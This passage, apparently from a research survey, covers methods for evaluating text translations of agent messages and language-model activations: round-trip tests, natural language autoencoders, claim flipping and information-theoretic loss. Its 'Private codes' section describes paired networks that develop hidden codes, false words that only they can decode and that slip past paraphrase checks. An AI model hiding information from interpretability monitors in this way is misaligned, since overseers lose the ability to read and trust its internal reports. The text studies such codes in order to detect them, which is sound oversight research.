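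### Comparisons that test the channel

Papers on latent communication more often compare latent agents with agents that write to each other in text from the start. This can help someone choose a channel, but it doesn't test a translation, because the text agents have no latent message to translate. They also reason as they write, so their messages may contain conclusions that the latent agents never reached.

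The results of these comparisons conflict. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* reports an average gain of 2.8% over text when the agents work in sequence. Yang and colleagues reran LatentMAS on seven benchmarks and added a control in which the last agent received the earlier agents' instructions but none of their messages.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 79.16% | 81.64% |
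| Messages written as text | 80.56% | 82.99% |
| Latent messages | 72.92% | 64.20% |

Liu declines to rank methods by their published results, since papers differ in models, hardware, context lengths and baselines.

A recovered share has no meaning when the native messages do worse than no messages, as they did in Yang and colleagues' runs. A translation that conveyed nothing would have beaten the original. The gap was largest in programming, where Qwen3-8B solved 81.71% of the HumanEval+ tasks with instructions only and 29.88% with latent messages, which often led to invalid or unparseable code. Removing one transformation that LatentMAS applies to the hidden states largely restored performance, so much of the harm came from the form in which the model received the messages. Any translation into text would avoid that problem and could raise the success rate by about 50 points without conveying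 any of the content.

Copying the sender's information into the receiver's prompt isn't a translation either. Cheng and colleagues did this to check that their signal-word task was solvable, and they explicitly don't treat it as a text version of the channel. With Mistral-Nemo, the receiver was right 84 to 86% of the time when given the relayed cache and almost always when given the copied facts. A translator of those caches that scored 100% might be better than the receiver at reading them, but an evaluator should first check whether the translator had seen the sender's facts.

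### Good outcomes from poor translations

A listener that can succeed from context will do well with almost any translation. The other-example control used by Zhang and Emu can reveal this. A stricter check is to change one fact that the speaker sees, translate the new message, and see whether the listener's action changes to match. Gazzaev and colleagues did this with original messages. When they replaced the sender's fact, the receiver in their smaller system changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9%. With translated messages, the same procedure would credit a translator only for the facts it passes on.

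Many tasks use only a fraction of the information in a message. Suppose a speaker's message identifies one of eight equally common animals, four of them mammals, and so carries 3 bits. A translator that reports only "a mammal" or "not a mammal" passes on 1 bit. If the listener has to choose between pictures of two different animals, exactly one will be a mammal in four games out of seven. The listener wins those games and guesses in the rest, so it wins 79% overall, a recovered share of 57%. If all eight animals are on offer, the same translation wins 25% of games and recovers 14%. The outcome reflects the whole message only if the game offers about as many alternatives as the message can distinguish.

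A false translation can even lead the listener to the right action. Andreas and colleagues describe a game with three shapes in which the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small", according to the size of the target. One language has a word for each shape, while the other has only a word for shapes with few sides and a word for shapes with many. The target is a large hexagon. "Many" is the more accurate translation, but it could also mean the small shape with many sides. "Few" is false, but it makes the listener think of a large shape and pull the right lever. A translator trained to maximize the listener's success would learn to choose "few".

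Listeners who get feedback can adapt to a translation that is wrong but consistent. In the card game with equally common colors, if the translator swaps "red" and "blue", a listener who trusts the words has a 10% chance of winning the first round. If the listener sees the card after every bet and starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the words are swapped, then by Bayes' rule, betting against the words becomes the better choice once misleading messages outnumber correct ones by three. Over 100 rounds, such a listener wins about 87 on average, compared with 90 for a correct translation, so the average hides an error that the first few rounds would have revealed.

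People learn from repeated play. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), people played repeated games with a model that described photographs or abstract shapes. The listeners became more accurate as the games went on, even though the model's messages became shorter. The model had been trained to use such conventions, so the improvement was the goal. In an interchange test, a similar improvement could mean that listeners were learning the translator's errors.

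Players can also learn to succeed without messages. *Mastering emergent language* found that agents with a guide gradually relied less on the guide's messages, so success late in a long test may reveal little about the messages.

An evaluator can avoid most of this adaptation by giving no feedback, or by counting only each listener's first rounds. If the listeners have already played many rounds, the evaluator can check whether they have adapted by sending them a few messages in ordinary English. A listener who has learned that "red" means blue will lose most of the bets on these messages.

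## Translating back: round-trip tests

In a round-trip test, a back-translator turns the translation back into a protocol message. The evaluator can compare this message with the original, or send it to the native listener and check whether the listener still makes the right choice. Neither version needs a caption or a human reader, so a round-trip test can cover every message the agents sent, including those about things nobody has described.

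The version with the listener, which Levy and colleagues suggest, is the better choice when a protocol has synonyms. Suppose a speaker uses symbols 7 and 9 interchangeably for red cards, and a 7 comes back as a 9. The listener bets on red either way, but a symbol-by-symbol comparison counts an error even though the meaning is unchanged.

Back-translation is also a training method, which Levy and colleagues used to teach their system to translate messages into English and back. This method trains a system to do what the round-trip test measures, so if the system restores its own messages, that mainly shows that its two directions of translation agree with each other.

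### What a restored message proves

In the card game with equally common colors, 7 stands for red and 4 for blue nine times in ten. A co-trained back-translator learns whatever wording its translator uses. An independent one can learn from people's descriptions of the cards, each paired with the symbol the speaker sent for that card. So it turns "red" into 7 and "blue" into 4, and has to guess when a text doesn't indicate the color. The table shows how often each would restore the original symbol.

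| Text for 7 | Text for 4 | Co-trained back-translator | Independent back-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red card" | "blue card" | 100% | 100% |
| "blue card" | "red card" | 100% | 0% |
| "a card" | "the card" | 100% | 50% |
| "seven" | "four" | 100% | 50% |
| "torn red card" | "torn blue card" | 100% | 100% |

The co-trained back-translator restores every message, even from texts that a reader would misunderstand or not understand at all. The independent back-translator exposes the swapped colors, the code hidden in the articles, and the translator that merely spells out the symbol, all of which a measure of information loss would miss.

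The texts in the last row call the cards torn, which is false, but neither back-translator penalizes them. "Torn" appears in both texts, so it doesn't make the symbols harder to tell apart. A round-trip test rewards a text for distinguishing one message from another, and a false statement lowers the score only if it interferes with that. "A red card" overstates what the symbol 7 conveys, but for the same reason, the back-translators recover 7 from it as reliably as from "probably a red card".

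A failed round trip is harder to interpret, because either direction may have caused the failure. If the translator preserves 90% of the details and the back-translator preserves 80% of those, 72% come back. The evaluator can test the back-translator separately by giving it new human descriptions. In the card game, it would recover the speaker's symbol from 90% of these descriptions, because the speaker sends the wrong symbol for one card in ten. A good translation can score higher, as in the first row, because it describes the symbol instead of the card.

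### Round trips between human languages

Researchers in machine translation tried round trips long before anyone applied them to machine protocols. An evaluator translates an English sentence into German and back, then measures how closely the result matches the original. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) calls this method a natural choice when no human translation is available for comparison.

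Round-trip tests have had mixed results. Crone, Power and Weldon (2021), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, write that many earlier attempts failed and that researchers disagree about whether the method can work. Part of the problem is that BLEU, which scores word overlap, penalizes a sentence that returns with the same meaning in different words. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* cites a 2010 study by Aiken and Park, in which people's ratings of the returned sentences correlated with their ratings of the translations. Round trips may therefore provide some evidence of quality that word overlap misses. Crone and colleagues compared the sentences by meaning instead, using vectors from a language model. Their method still did worse than the best alternatives of the time, though they think it may be useful for some language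 pairs.

Systems for human languages can learn from texts that people translated, which tie each word to its usual meaning, but two networks that learn only from each other have no such tie. In 2017, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler reported that CycleGAN, a system that converts images from one style into another and back, hid information about the source image in the converted one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) cites this as the first case of a problem that also affects translation into words.

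### Natural language autoencoders

The largest trial of round-trip scoring translates the activations of a single language model, up to the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rather than messages between agents (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An activation is the vector that one layer of the model computes at one position in a text. It isn't addressed to anyone, so no native listener can judge a restored one.

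A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks, both adapted from the model under study:

1. The verbalizer is a copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's vector, and writes a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and outputs a vector.
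3. Joint training adjusts the reconstructor so that its vector gets closer to the original. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared distance between original and restored vectors) / (mean squared distance between original vectors and their average)

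It is 1 for perfect restoration and 0 for a system that always outputs the average activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. One of the two ways they keep it readable is a warm start before the joint training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described the features that a model would use to predict what comes next. Both networks then learned from these descriptions paired with the corresponding activations, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while the variance explained went up.

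The other safeguard is a KL-divergence penalty, which lowers the reward when the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the descriptions are fluent because of the warm start and this penalty, so fluency is not a sign of accuracy.

Joint training raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8, but it takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

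A figure of 0.7 is an average over distances between vectors, and a few broad properties of the text can account for most of the distance. It does not mean that 70% of the description is true, or that the description covers 70% of what the activation holds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what the activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative during training, although one of the gains was only from 83% to 86%. Opus 4.6 had a lower variance explained than the two smaller Claude models throughout, yet its descriptions did best in four of the five tests. The models differ in ways that complicate this comparison, but variance explained clearly can't be used to rank translators of different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would do well on all five tests,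 so the results don't show an advantage over a context-only translator.

The verbalizer's output also contained many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighboring positions in the text were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the score kept rising.

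A simple model shows why training does little to correct false details. Suppose one detail accounts for a share v of the variance, and the verbalizer gets it right with probability q and otherwise names a random alternative. The best reconstructor then moves its vector only a fraction q of the way toward what the text indicates, and the detail adds q²v to the variance explained. If v is 0.5% and q is 25%, it adds 0.0003. Doubling the verbalizer's accuracy to 50% would add another 0.0009. The reconstructor learns to discount unreliable kinds of claims, so the verbalizer then gains almost nothing by getting such a claim right.

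### Flipping single claims

A translation can have a high round-trip score as a whole while most of its statements contribute nothing to it. Dingeto tested this with a publicly released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model of seven billion parameters. The test, called claim flipping, has four steps:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation from ordinary web text, and a language model picks out the specific claims in the description.
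2. A language model replaces one claim with an alternative and leaves everything else as it was.
3. The reconstructor turns both versions into vectors.
4. The claim counts as grounded if the edited version's score is lower than the original's by more than a fixed threshold.

The score here is the cosine of the angle between the restored vector and the true activation, rescaled so that mismatched pairs average 0 and a perfect match gets 1:

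score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor), where the floor is the average cosine of mismatched pairs

The unedited descriptions scored 0.84. Of their 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05, and 1.6% at 0.10. At the 0.05 threshold, the score depended on only about 32 claims.

Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the score responds weakly even to content that is present. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related method recovered it only 28% of the time. The simple model above leads to the same conclusion. If the verbalizer's claim is true, flipping it lowers the explained variance by 2qv, which is 0.0025 with the same numbers. This drop is far below all three thresholds, though it isn't on quite the same scale as Dingeto's score. The reconstructor may therefore have used some of the claims that failed the test.

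Other evidence suggests that most of the details were never in the activation. Dingeto trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to read facts directly from the vectors. At a single position, they recovered specific facts with an accuracy of about 6% after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. In another experiment, 74.7% of the claims in randomly chosen descriptions were false. Having a separate model pick the best of five descriptions only reduced this to 68.8%, so an evaluator can't fix the problem by asking the verbalizer several times.

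Claim flipping depends on edits that change only the intended claim. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor did this in 68.4% of cases. Most of its other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger. Gemma-4-12B, the editor used for the final figures, changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

To find out what the score does depend on, Dingeto altered whole descriptions.

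| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms for individual words | 0.70 | 83% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Words in random order | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The score holds up when the description is reworded but not when its content words are removed, so it depends on what the description is broadly about. The descriptions also do more than repeat the input. The score was only 0.27 when the reconstructor received the original text instead of a description, though part of the difference arises because the reconstructor was trained on text in the style of the descriptions.

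Denamganaï measured the angles involved, using a released pair for a model of the same family. Replacing one word in a description moved the restored vector by 1.6 degrees on average. The vector was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and the movement was almost at a right angle to this error, so it hardly increased the distance. On a sphere, the two angles combine as

cos 22° × cos 1.6° ≈ cos 22.06°

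which is an increase of 0.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for descriptions with one false claim, such as "copyright" where the conversation was about trademarks. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalized a true description in new words more than a false one in the old words.

### Private codes

Most of the claims in Dingeto's audit of the Qwen pair had no effect on the score, but in experiments with made-up stories, Dingeto found false claims that had a large effect. A small language model was trained on 120,000 stories built from one template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activation couldn't contain the last two.

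In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror and went on to paint. This description scored 0.94. Flipping "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while flipping "Mia", the only true word of the four, lowered it by 0.01. The reconstructor relied on three false words, one of them about an event the model hadn't read about yet.

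Such words are a private code that the two networks have come to use to represent something in the activation, regardless of what the words mean in English. These codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the affected blanks, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. For the blanks with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop can't be explained by the independent reconstructor simply being worse at interpreting descriptions. Training the independent reconstructor on differently phrased sentences gave nearly the same result.

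These results come from small models and artificial stories. The closest thing to a replication is an experiment with Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. In the control version, 48% of the words the verbalizer named were grounded, but only 6% were true.

Tests on larger systems have found little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points, and translated them into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions and measured the damage as a percentage of the damage from substituting another activation's description. The median was 2.1% for rewording and 15.2% for shuffling the same words. But 5% of the rewordings exceeded 25%, even though a tested judge considered their meaning unchanged. The outside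 model also came from the same family as the verbalizer, so any tendencies they share could hide a convention.

But paraphrasing can't detect the kind of code that Dingeto found. A paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still places her at a market, and so does a French translation. If "market" is the code for something else, the reconstructor can still decode it. Passing a rewording test is therefore evidence against codes in the choice of words, such as "a card" versus "the card", but not against codes in the choice of claims. To find those, an evaluator has to check the claims against the facts and bring in an independent reader.

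Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study by training additional classifiers alongside it to predict certain facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. After this change, the stories contained no codes, and new verbalizers got the chosen facts right almost every time. With Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6% to 44%. The equivalent for a machine protocol would be to retrain the agents, which could change the code that the evaluator wanted to translate.

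### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't certify a description even when no code is involved, because a text can identify a state without describing what it does. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from those words alone. If the claim about softening bad news adds nothing, the evaluator could delete it, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and get the same score.

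Denamganaï's results fit this argument. Descriptions with one false claim were still matched to their own activation, from a set of 40, in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for unedited descriptions. An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to contradict it. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim increased the error more, on average, than losing a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, so the reconstructor may be responding to how close a claim is to the subject, and true claims are usually the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the input text. The experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with the text, which nobody can check by reading it.

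The best evidence against Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the result to change the model's behavior. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of the model's state so that it presented even numbers as penalized. They converted the old and new descriptions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. If the description were only a label for the state, we would have no reason to expect the edit's effect to fit the ordinary meaning of "penalized".

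Šekrst and Geld accept the result but not the conclusion. The model's behavior confirmed the description, but a wrong description that led to the same vector would have had the same score. They add that the vector may work like an instruction that even numbers are penalized, so its effect doesn't prove that the original state was a belief about rewards. The experiment does show that the reconstructor connects some English words with the right directions in the model, but not which other descriptions would pass the same test, and the score can't predict that. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, the rhyme changed only about half the time.

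Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits routine. If editing a claim doesn't move the restored vector, the evaluator marks the claim as unverified. If the vector does move, the evaluator adds the change in the vector to the model's activation and checks whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

Round-trip tests are easier with a machine protocol because the native listener is available. The evaluator changes "red" to "blue" in a translation, translates it back, and sends the result to the listener, which should now bet on blue. This check can even expose a translator that swaps the two colors together with its co-trained back-translator. Such a translator renders a 7, which means red, as "blue". When the evaluator changes "blue" to "red", the back-translator returns a 4, and the listener bets on blue instead of red.

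### A protocol for evaluators

Together, the audits and the suggestion by Levy and colleagues lead to the following procedure.

1. Choose how to compare the original and restored messages. For symbols, use the native listener's choices. For vectors without a listener, use a rescaled cosine with a floor from mismatched pairs.
2. Train an independent back-translator on human descriptions of what the speaker observed, each paired with the speaker's message. It should start from a different language model than the translator and never see the translator's output. Measure how well it does on new human descriptions.
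3. Score the same translations with the co-trained and the independent back-translator, and report both results. A large gap suggests a private code, provided that the independent one reads true claims well.
4. Have an outside model paraphrase the translations, and separately mask their content words. If a translation works through its meaning, it keeps most of its score after the paraphrase and loses nearly all of it after the masking.
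5. Flip single claims and confirm that each edit changed nothing else. Include some claims whose content is known to be in the message, to find out what share of them the test detects.
6. Check each claim against the record of what the speaker observed, and combine the result with that of the flip.

| | Flipping the claim lowers the score | Flipping the claim makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true of the speaker's situation | The message probably contains it | The translator may have taken it from the context, or the effect is too small to detect |
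| Claim is false | A private code, or a faithful translation of a wrong message | An unsupported addition |

An evaluator with enough resources can also train another pair as a control, warm-starting it on deliberately false descriptions. If that pair restores messages about as well as the original pair, the score can't be evidence that the original pair's text is true.

Claims that are false but lower the score when flipped need the most care, because they can come from either a correct translation or a private code that only the translator and its partner share. When the speaker in the card game sends a 7 for a blue card, the correct translation, "probably red", is false for that card, and flipping it to "probably blue" changes the restored symbol, just as it would with a private code. The independent back-translator separates the two cases because it still returns a 7 for "probably red",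 since people use "red" for the cards that usually get a 7, but it can't decode a private code.

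## Measuring the information a translation loses

A round-trip test shows whether one back-translator can recover a message from its translation. But the information lost is only what no reader could recover from the translation, even one who knew all the translator's habits.

Let X be the speaker's state, M the message and T the text. The speaker turns X into M, and the translator, which sees only M, turns M into T. The data processing inequality applies to any chain of this kind. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give it as the rule that computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. For a translation, this means

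I(X;T) ≤ I(X;M)

information loss = I(X;M) − I(X;T)

The loss is therefore never negative. It equals I(X;M | T), the information the message would still add for someone who had read the text. In the earlier game with eight equally common animals, a text that gives only "a mammal" or "not a mammal" conveys 1 of the message's 3 bits, so the loss is 2 bits.

A translator that learned from captions still satisfies the inequality. It may add a mouse to every laptop, but it does so whether or not the picture shows one, so the addition contains no information about this picture. The chain breaks if the translator sees something else about the round, such as the pictures on offer. The text can then carry information that the message lacks, and the loss can be negative. To prevent this, the evaluator conditions both terms on the context C and computes I(X;M | C) − I(X;T | C). If the result is still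 clearly negative, either the translator had access to something else or the estimate is wrong.

### Loss and misreading add up to the belief score

The belief score compares the belief that the message justifies, p(x|m), with the reader's belief, q(x|t). Its average over rounds, written E, splits into two parts:

E[KL(p(x|m) ‖ q(x|t))] = [I(X;M) − I(X;T)] + E[KL(p(x|t) ‖ q(x|t))]

Here p(x|t) is the belief of an ideal reader, who knows how often the translator writes t in each state. The first part is the information loss and the second is the misreading. This is a derivation from standard identities, not an experimental finding, and it takes three steps:

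1. The text depends on the state only through the message, so p(x|m) is also the right belief for someone who has both. The left side is therefore the average of log[p(x|m) / q(x|t)] over all rounds.
2. That logarithm equals log[p(x|m) / p(x|t)] + log[p(x|t) / q(x|t)].
3. I(X;M) is the average of log[p(x|m) / p(x)], and I(X;T) is the average of log[p(x|t) / p(x)]. Subtracting them cancels p(x), so the first logarithm averages to the information loss. The second averages to the misreading.

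Suppose a translator in the card game, with equally common colors, writes the wrong color one time in ten at random. The text then matches the card in 82% of rounds and carries 0.32 of the message's 0.53 bits, so the translation loses 0.21 bits. A reader who expects the text to match the card nine times in ten is slightly overconfident, which adds 0.04 bits of misreading and brings the belief score to 0.25. A reader who learned the translator's error rate would avoid the misreading but could not recover the 0.21 bits.

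When the context varies, the identity holds if we weight each context by how often it occurs with the message. Andreas and colleagues weight contexts differently in their score q, so q doesn't always equal this sum.

Mutual information can't detect a translation that is consistently wrong. If a translator has a different name for each of the eight animals, it can assign the names to the messages in 40,320 ways. As with the swapped colors in the card game, every assignment has zero loss, but only one is correct. All the others misread some of the messages, so an evaluator should never report the loss alone.

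### Counting symbols

With few symbols and few states, an evaluator can count how often each symbol occurs in each state and put the frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result is too high on average, because in a finite sample even unrelated things look slightly related. If every symbol sometimes occurs in every state, the excess over N rounds is approximately

(number of states − 1) × (number of symbols − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

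With eight animals, 64 symbols and 1,000 rounds, counting overestimates the information in the symbols by 0.32 bits. Suppose that many of the symbols are synonyms and the translator merges all 64 into eight phrases without losing any information. Counting overestimates the information in the text by only 0.04 bits, so it shows a loss of 0.28 bits that doesn't exist. The evaluator can estimate both errors by shuffling the animals among the rounds, which makes the true information zero, and then subtract each error from the corresponding measurement.

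The number of rounds needed depends on how strong a guarantee the evaluator wants. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives intervals that hold for any distribution. For two colors and two symbols, its formula requires about 265,000 rounds to get within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. The usual approximation, based on how much the logarithms vary between rounds, requires about 350 for the card game. The first number is larger because it covers the worst case. The paper also gives an improved interval that uses the observed frequencies.

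### Training a predictor

Counting doesn't work for vectors or long sentences, which hardly ever repeat. The evaluator can instead train one network to predict the state from the message and another to predict it from the text, then test both on new rounds. The log loss of a prediction is its penalty under the logarithmic rule, −log₂ of the probability given to the true state. No network can have an average log loss below the uncertainty that really remains, so

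I(X;M) ≥ H(X) − average log loss from messages

and the same holds for texts. H(X) is the uncertainty before any message arrives, which an evaluator who designed the game knows. Zhang and Emu use a lower bound of this kind to measure positive signaling in latent messages, and compare it with the result for shuffled labels.

The estimates of the information in a message and in its translation are both lower bounds, but their difference is not a bound on the loss. Suppose a message carries 3 bits and its translation carries 2.5, so the loss is 0.5. If a network recovers only 2.2 bits from the message vectors because they are hard to read, but 2.4 from the text, the estimated loss is −0.2.

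McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, estimate mutual information by subtracting one model's log loss from another's. Their estimate was 54.7 bits for pairs of English and German sentences that translate each other, and −2.6 bits for shuffled pairs, where it should be close to zero. With errors of that size, an evaluator couldn't detect a loss of one or two bits.

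Two other calculations are safer. The loss can't exceed the uncertainty that remains after reading the text, so the average log loss when predicting from the text is an upper bound. If it is 0.4 bits, the translation loses at most 0.4 bits, whatever the vectors contain. The second calculation compares a network given both the text and the message with one given only the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this quantity as the information in one variable that is usable beyond another. A network that can't extract information from the vectors can learn to ignore them, so the estimate is then zero rather than negative, apart from training error.

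Sample size limits how much information an estimator can certify. McAllester and Stratos prove that any method for computing a 99% confidence lower bound on mutual information from N samples, without assumptions about the distribution, will almost always return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 10,000 rounds, the limit is 34 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion rounds. The limit arises because a sample in which no message repeats could come from a protocol with roughly N² messages or from one with vastly more. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information.

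An evaluator therefore can't certify how much of the information in a whole vector survives translation. But if the vector identifies one of eight animals, its information about which animal is at most 3 bits, so the evaluator can measure how much of that survives.

### What a limited reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited skill. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them. They propose to measure what a reader from a specified family of predictors can use:

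usable information = lowest log loss without the text − lowest log loss with the text

In each case, the lowest log loss is the best average that any predictor in the family achieves. The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Decrypting a message makes more of its information usable, although *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing creates no new information. Similarly, a translation can raise the information a person can use from zero to several bits.

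Whether a consistent mistranslation counts as a loss depends on the family of predictors. Networks trained on the output of the card-game translator that swaps "red" and "blue" will learn the swap and recover all 0.53 bits. Suppose the family instead contains only two readers, one who takes the words at face value and one who ignores them and stays at fifty-fifty. Ignoring the text works better, so the usable information is zero and all 0.53 bits count as lost. That figure understates the harm to the literal reader, whose prediction is off by 2.54 bits. Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore their input, so usable information can show that a text is useless to a reader but not that it is misleading.

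Restricting the family of predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is simple enough, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. An evaluator who uses this measure should state which predictors were in the family, because the result applies only to them.

### Loss by attribute

If the state consists of attributes such as color, size and position, the evaluator can compute the loss separately for each to see what the translation left out, which a total in bits doesn't show. The table describes a hypothetical protocol for objects in four colors, two sizes and four positions from left to right, all equally common. The message gives color and position exactly and gets the size right nine times in ten. The translator writes texts like "a red one on the left side".

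| Attribute | Uncertainty before the message | Bits in the message | Bits in the text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Size | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Position | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 5.00 | 4.53 | 3.00 | 1.53 |

The text keeps 66% of the information but never mentions size, which the percentage alone doesn't show. The second column shows that almost half a bit of information about size was already missing from the message, so the translator isn't responsible for that part of the loss.

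The rows add up to the total only because the attributes vary independently and the message signals each one separately. If a symbol means "large and red, or small and blue" and all four combinations of size and color are equally common, it carries one bit about the pair but none about either attribute alone. An evaluator should also compute the loss for all attributes together. If that total is much larger than the sum of the rows, the translation has lost information about how the attributes combine.

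*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* shows why separate figures matter, although it measures accuracy instead of bits. It scored descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations over 500 training steps and averaged the scores over twelve runs. Every score rose in the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book excerpt was written, while the reconstruction of the activations kept improving. Scores for the age of a blog's author stayed flat.

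The paper suggests that a score can stop improving because the activation lacks the information, because training doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting it, or because the verbalizer hasn't learned to report it yet. The paper gives the first as the likely reason for author age, partly because a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, also infers age from the text less well than the other attributes. Training a predictor to recover age from the activations would test this more directly. If the predictor can't recover the age either, then the age wasn't lost in translation.

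The same paper also used a language model to reward true statements in the descriptions and penalize false ones. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. Vague wording reduces misreading but loses more information, so a translator that makes fewer false claims may also convey less. The paper therefore used the reward only in a short final phase, which made the claims more accurate with little damage to the other scores.

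### Loss and text length

A text of L tokens carries at most L × log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the publicly released verbalizers write an average of 130 tokens per activation. Liu estimates 15 to 17 bits per token, so 130 tokens can carry at most about 2,000 bits, or about 5% of a hidden state's raw capacity.

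However, comparing a translation with an activation's raw capacity exaggerates the loss. If an activation comes from one of a million positions in a collection of texts, it can carry at most about 20 bits identifying that position, and a short phrase could convey that much. Whether a translation is too short therefore depends on which activations the evaluator has chosen.

*Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the aim of rate-distortion theory as finding the best balance between the number of bits used for encoding and the quality of the reconstruction. To examine this trade-off in a translator, an evaluator can limit its output to, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 words and plot the information lost at each limit. If the loss is still falling at 40 words, the limit explains part of it. If the loss levels off above zero, more words won't help this translator. Evaluators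 should compare two translators at the same length, since the one that writes more has an advantage.

A translation probably loses details first. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) studied the opposite direction, compressing a text into a fixed number of vectors and then reconstructing it. With 64 vectors, the reconstructed text kept its topic and structure, but many words changed, including proper names. With 1,024 vectors, reconstruction was slightly better than with 256 for the longest texts but much worse for short ones. Having more room than needed may also make translations worse, as perhaps happened when Levy and colleagues' system added a mouse to fill out a caption.

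One description can also cover several activations, which saves time but averages their content. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that widening the window of activations made descriptions less likely to reveal a secret word the model was hiding, because the word was readable mainly at the start of the model's reply. Widening the window also made descriptions more likely to reveal that the model had invented a fact, as long as the window stayed within the invented passage. The best length and spacing therefore depend on the attribute.

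Not every lost bit matters to the listener. Du and colleagues compressed Interlat's messages to as few as eight vectors, and the receiving model remained competitive, so the task apparently didn't require most of the original message. An evaluator can weight the loss for each attribute by how much worse the listener does without it. In the table's example, the weighted loss is zero for a listener who sorts objects by color, but a full bit for one who has to fetch an object from its position. The evaluator should set these weights before seeing any translations and also publish the unweighted figures.

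### Losses measured so far

There are few published measurements of what text loses from machine messages, and most are not in bits. The closest work in method is on ordinary text. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied pairs of language models in which a small model summarizes a document and a larger one answers a question from the summary. They estimate how much information a summary z carries about its document x as the average of

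log [p(z|x) / average of p(z|x′) over all N documents x′]

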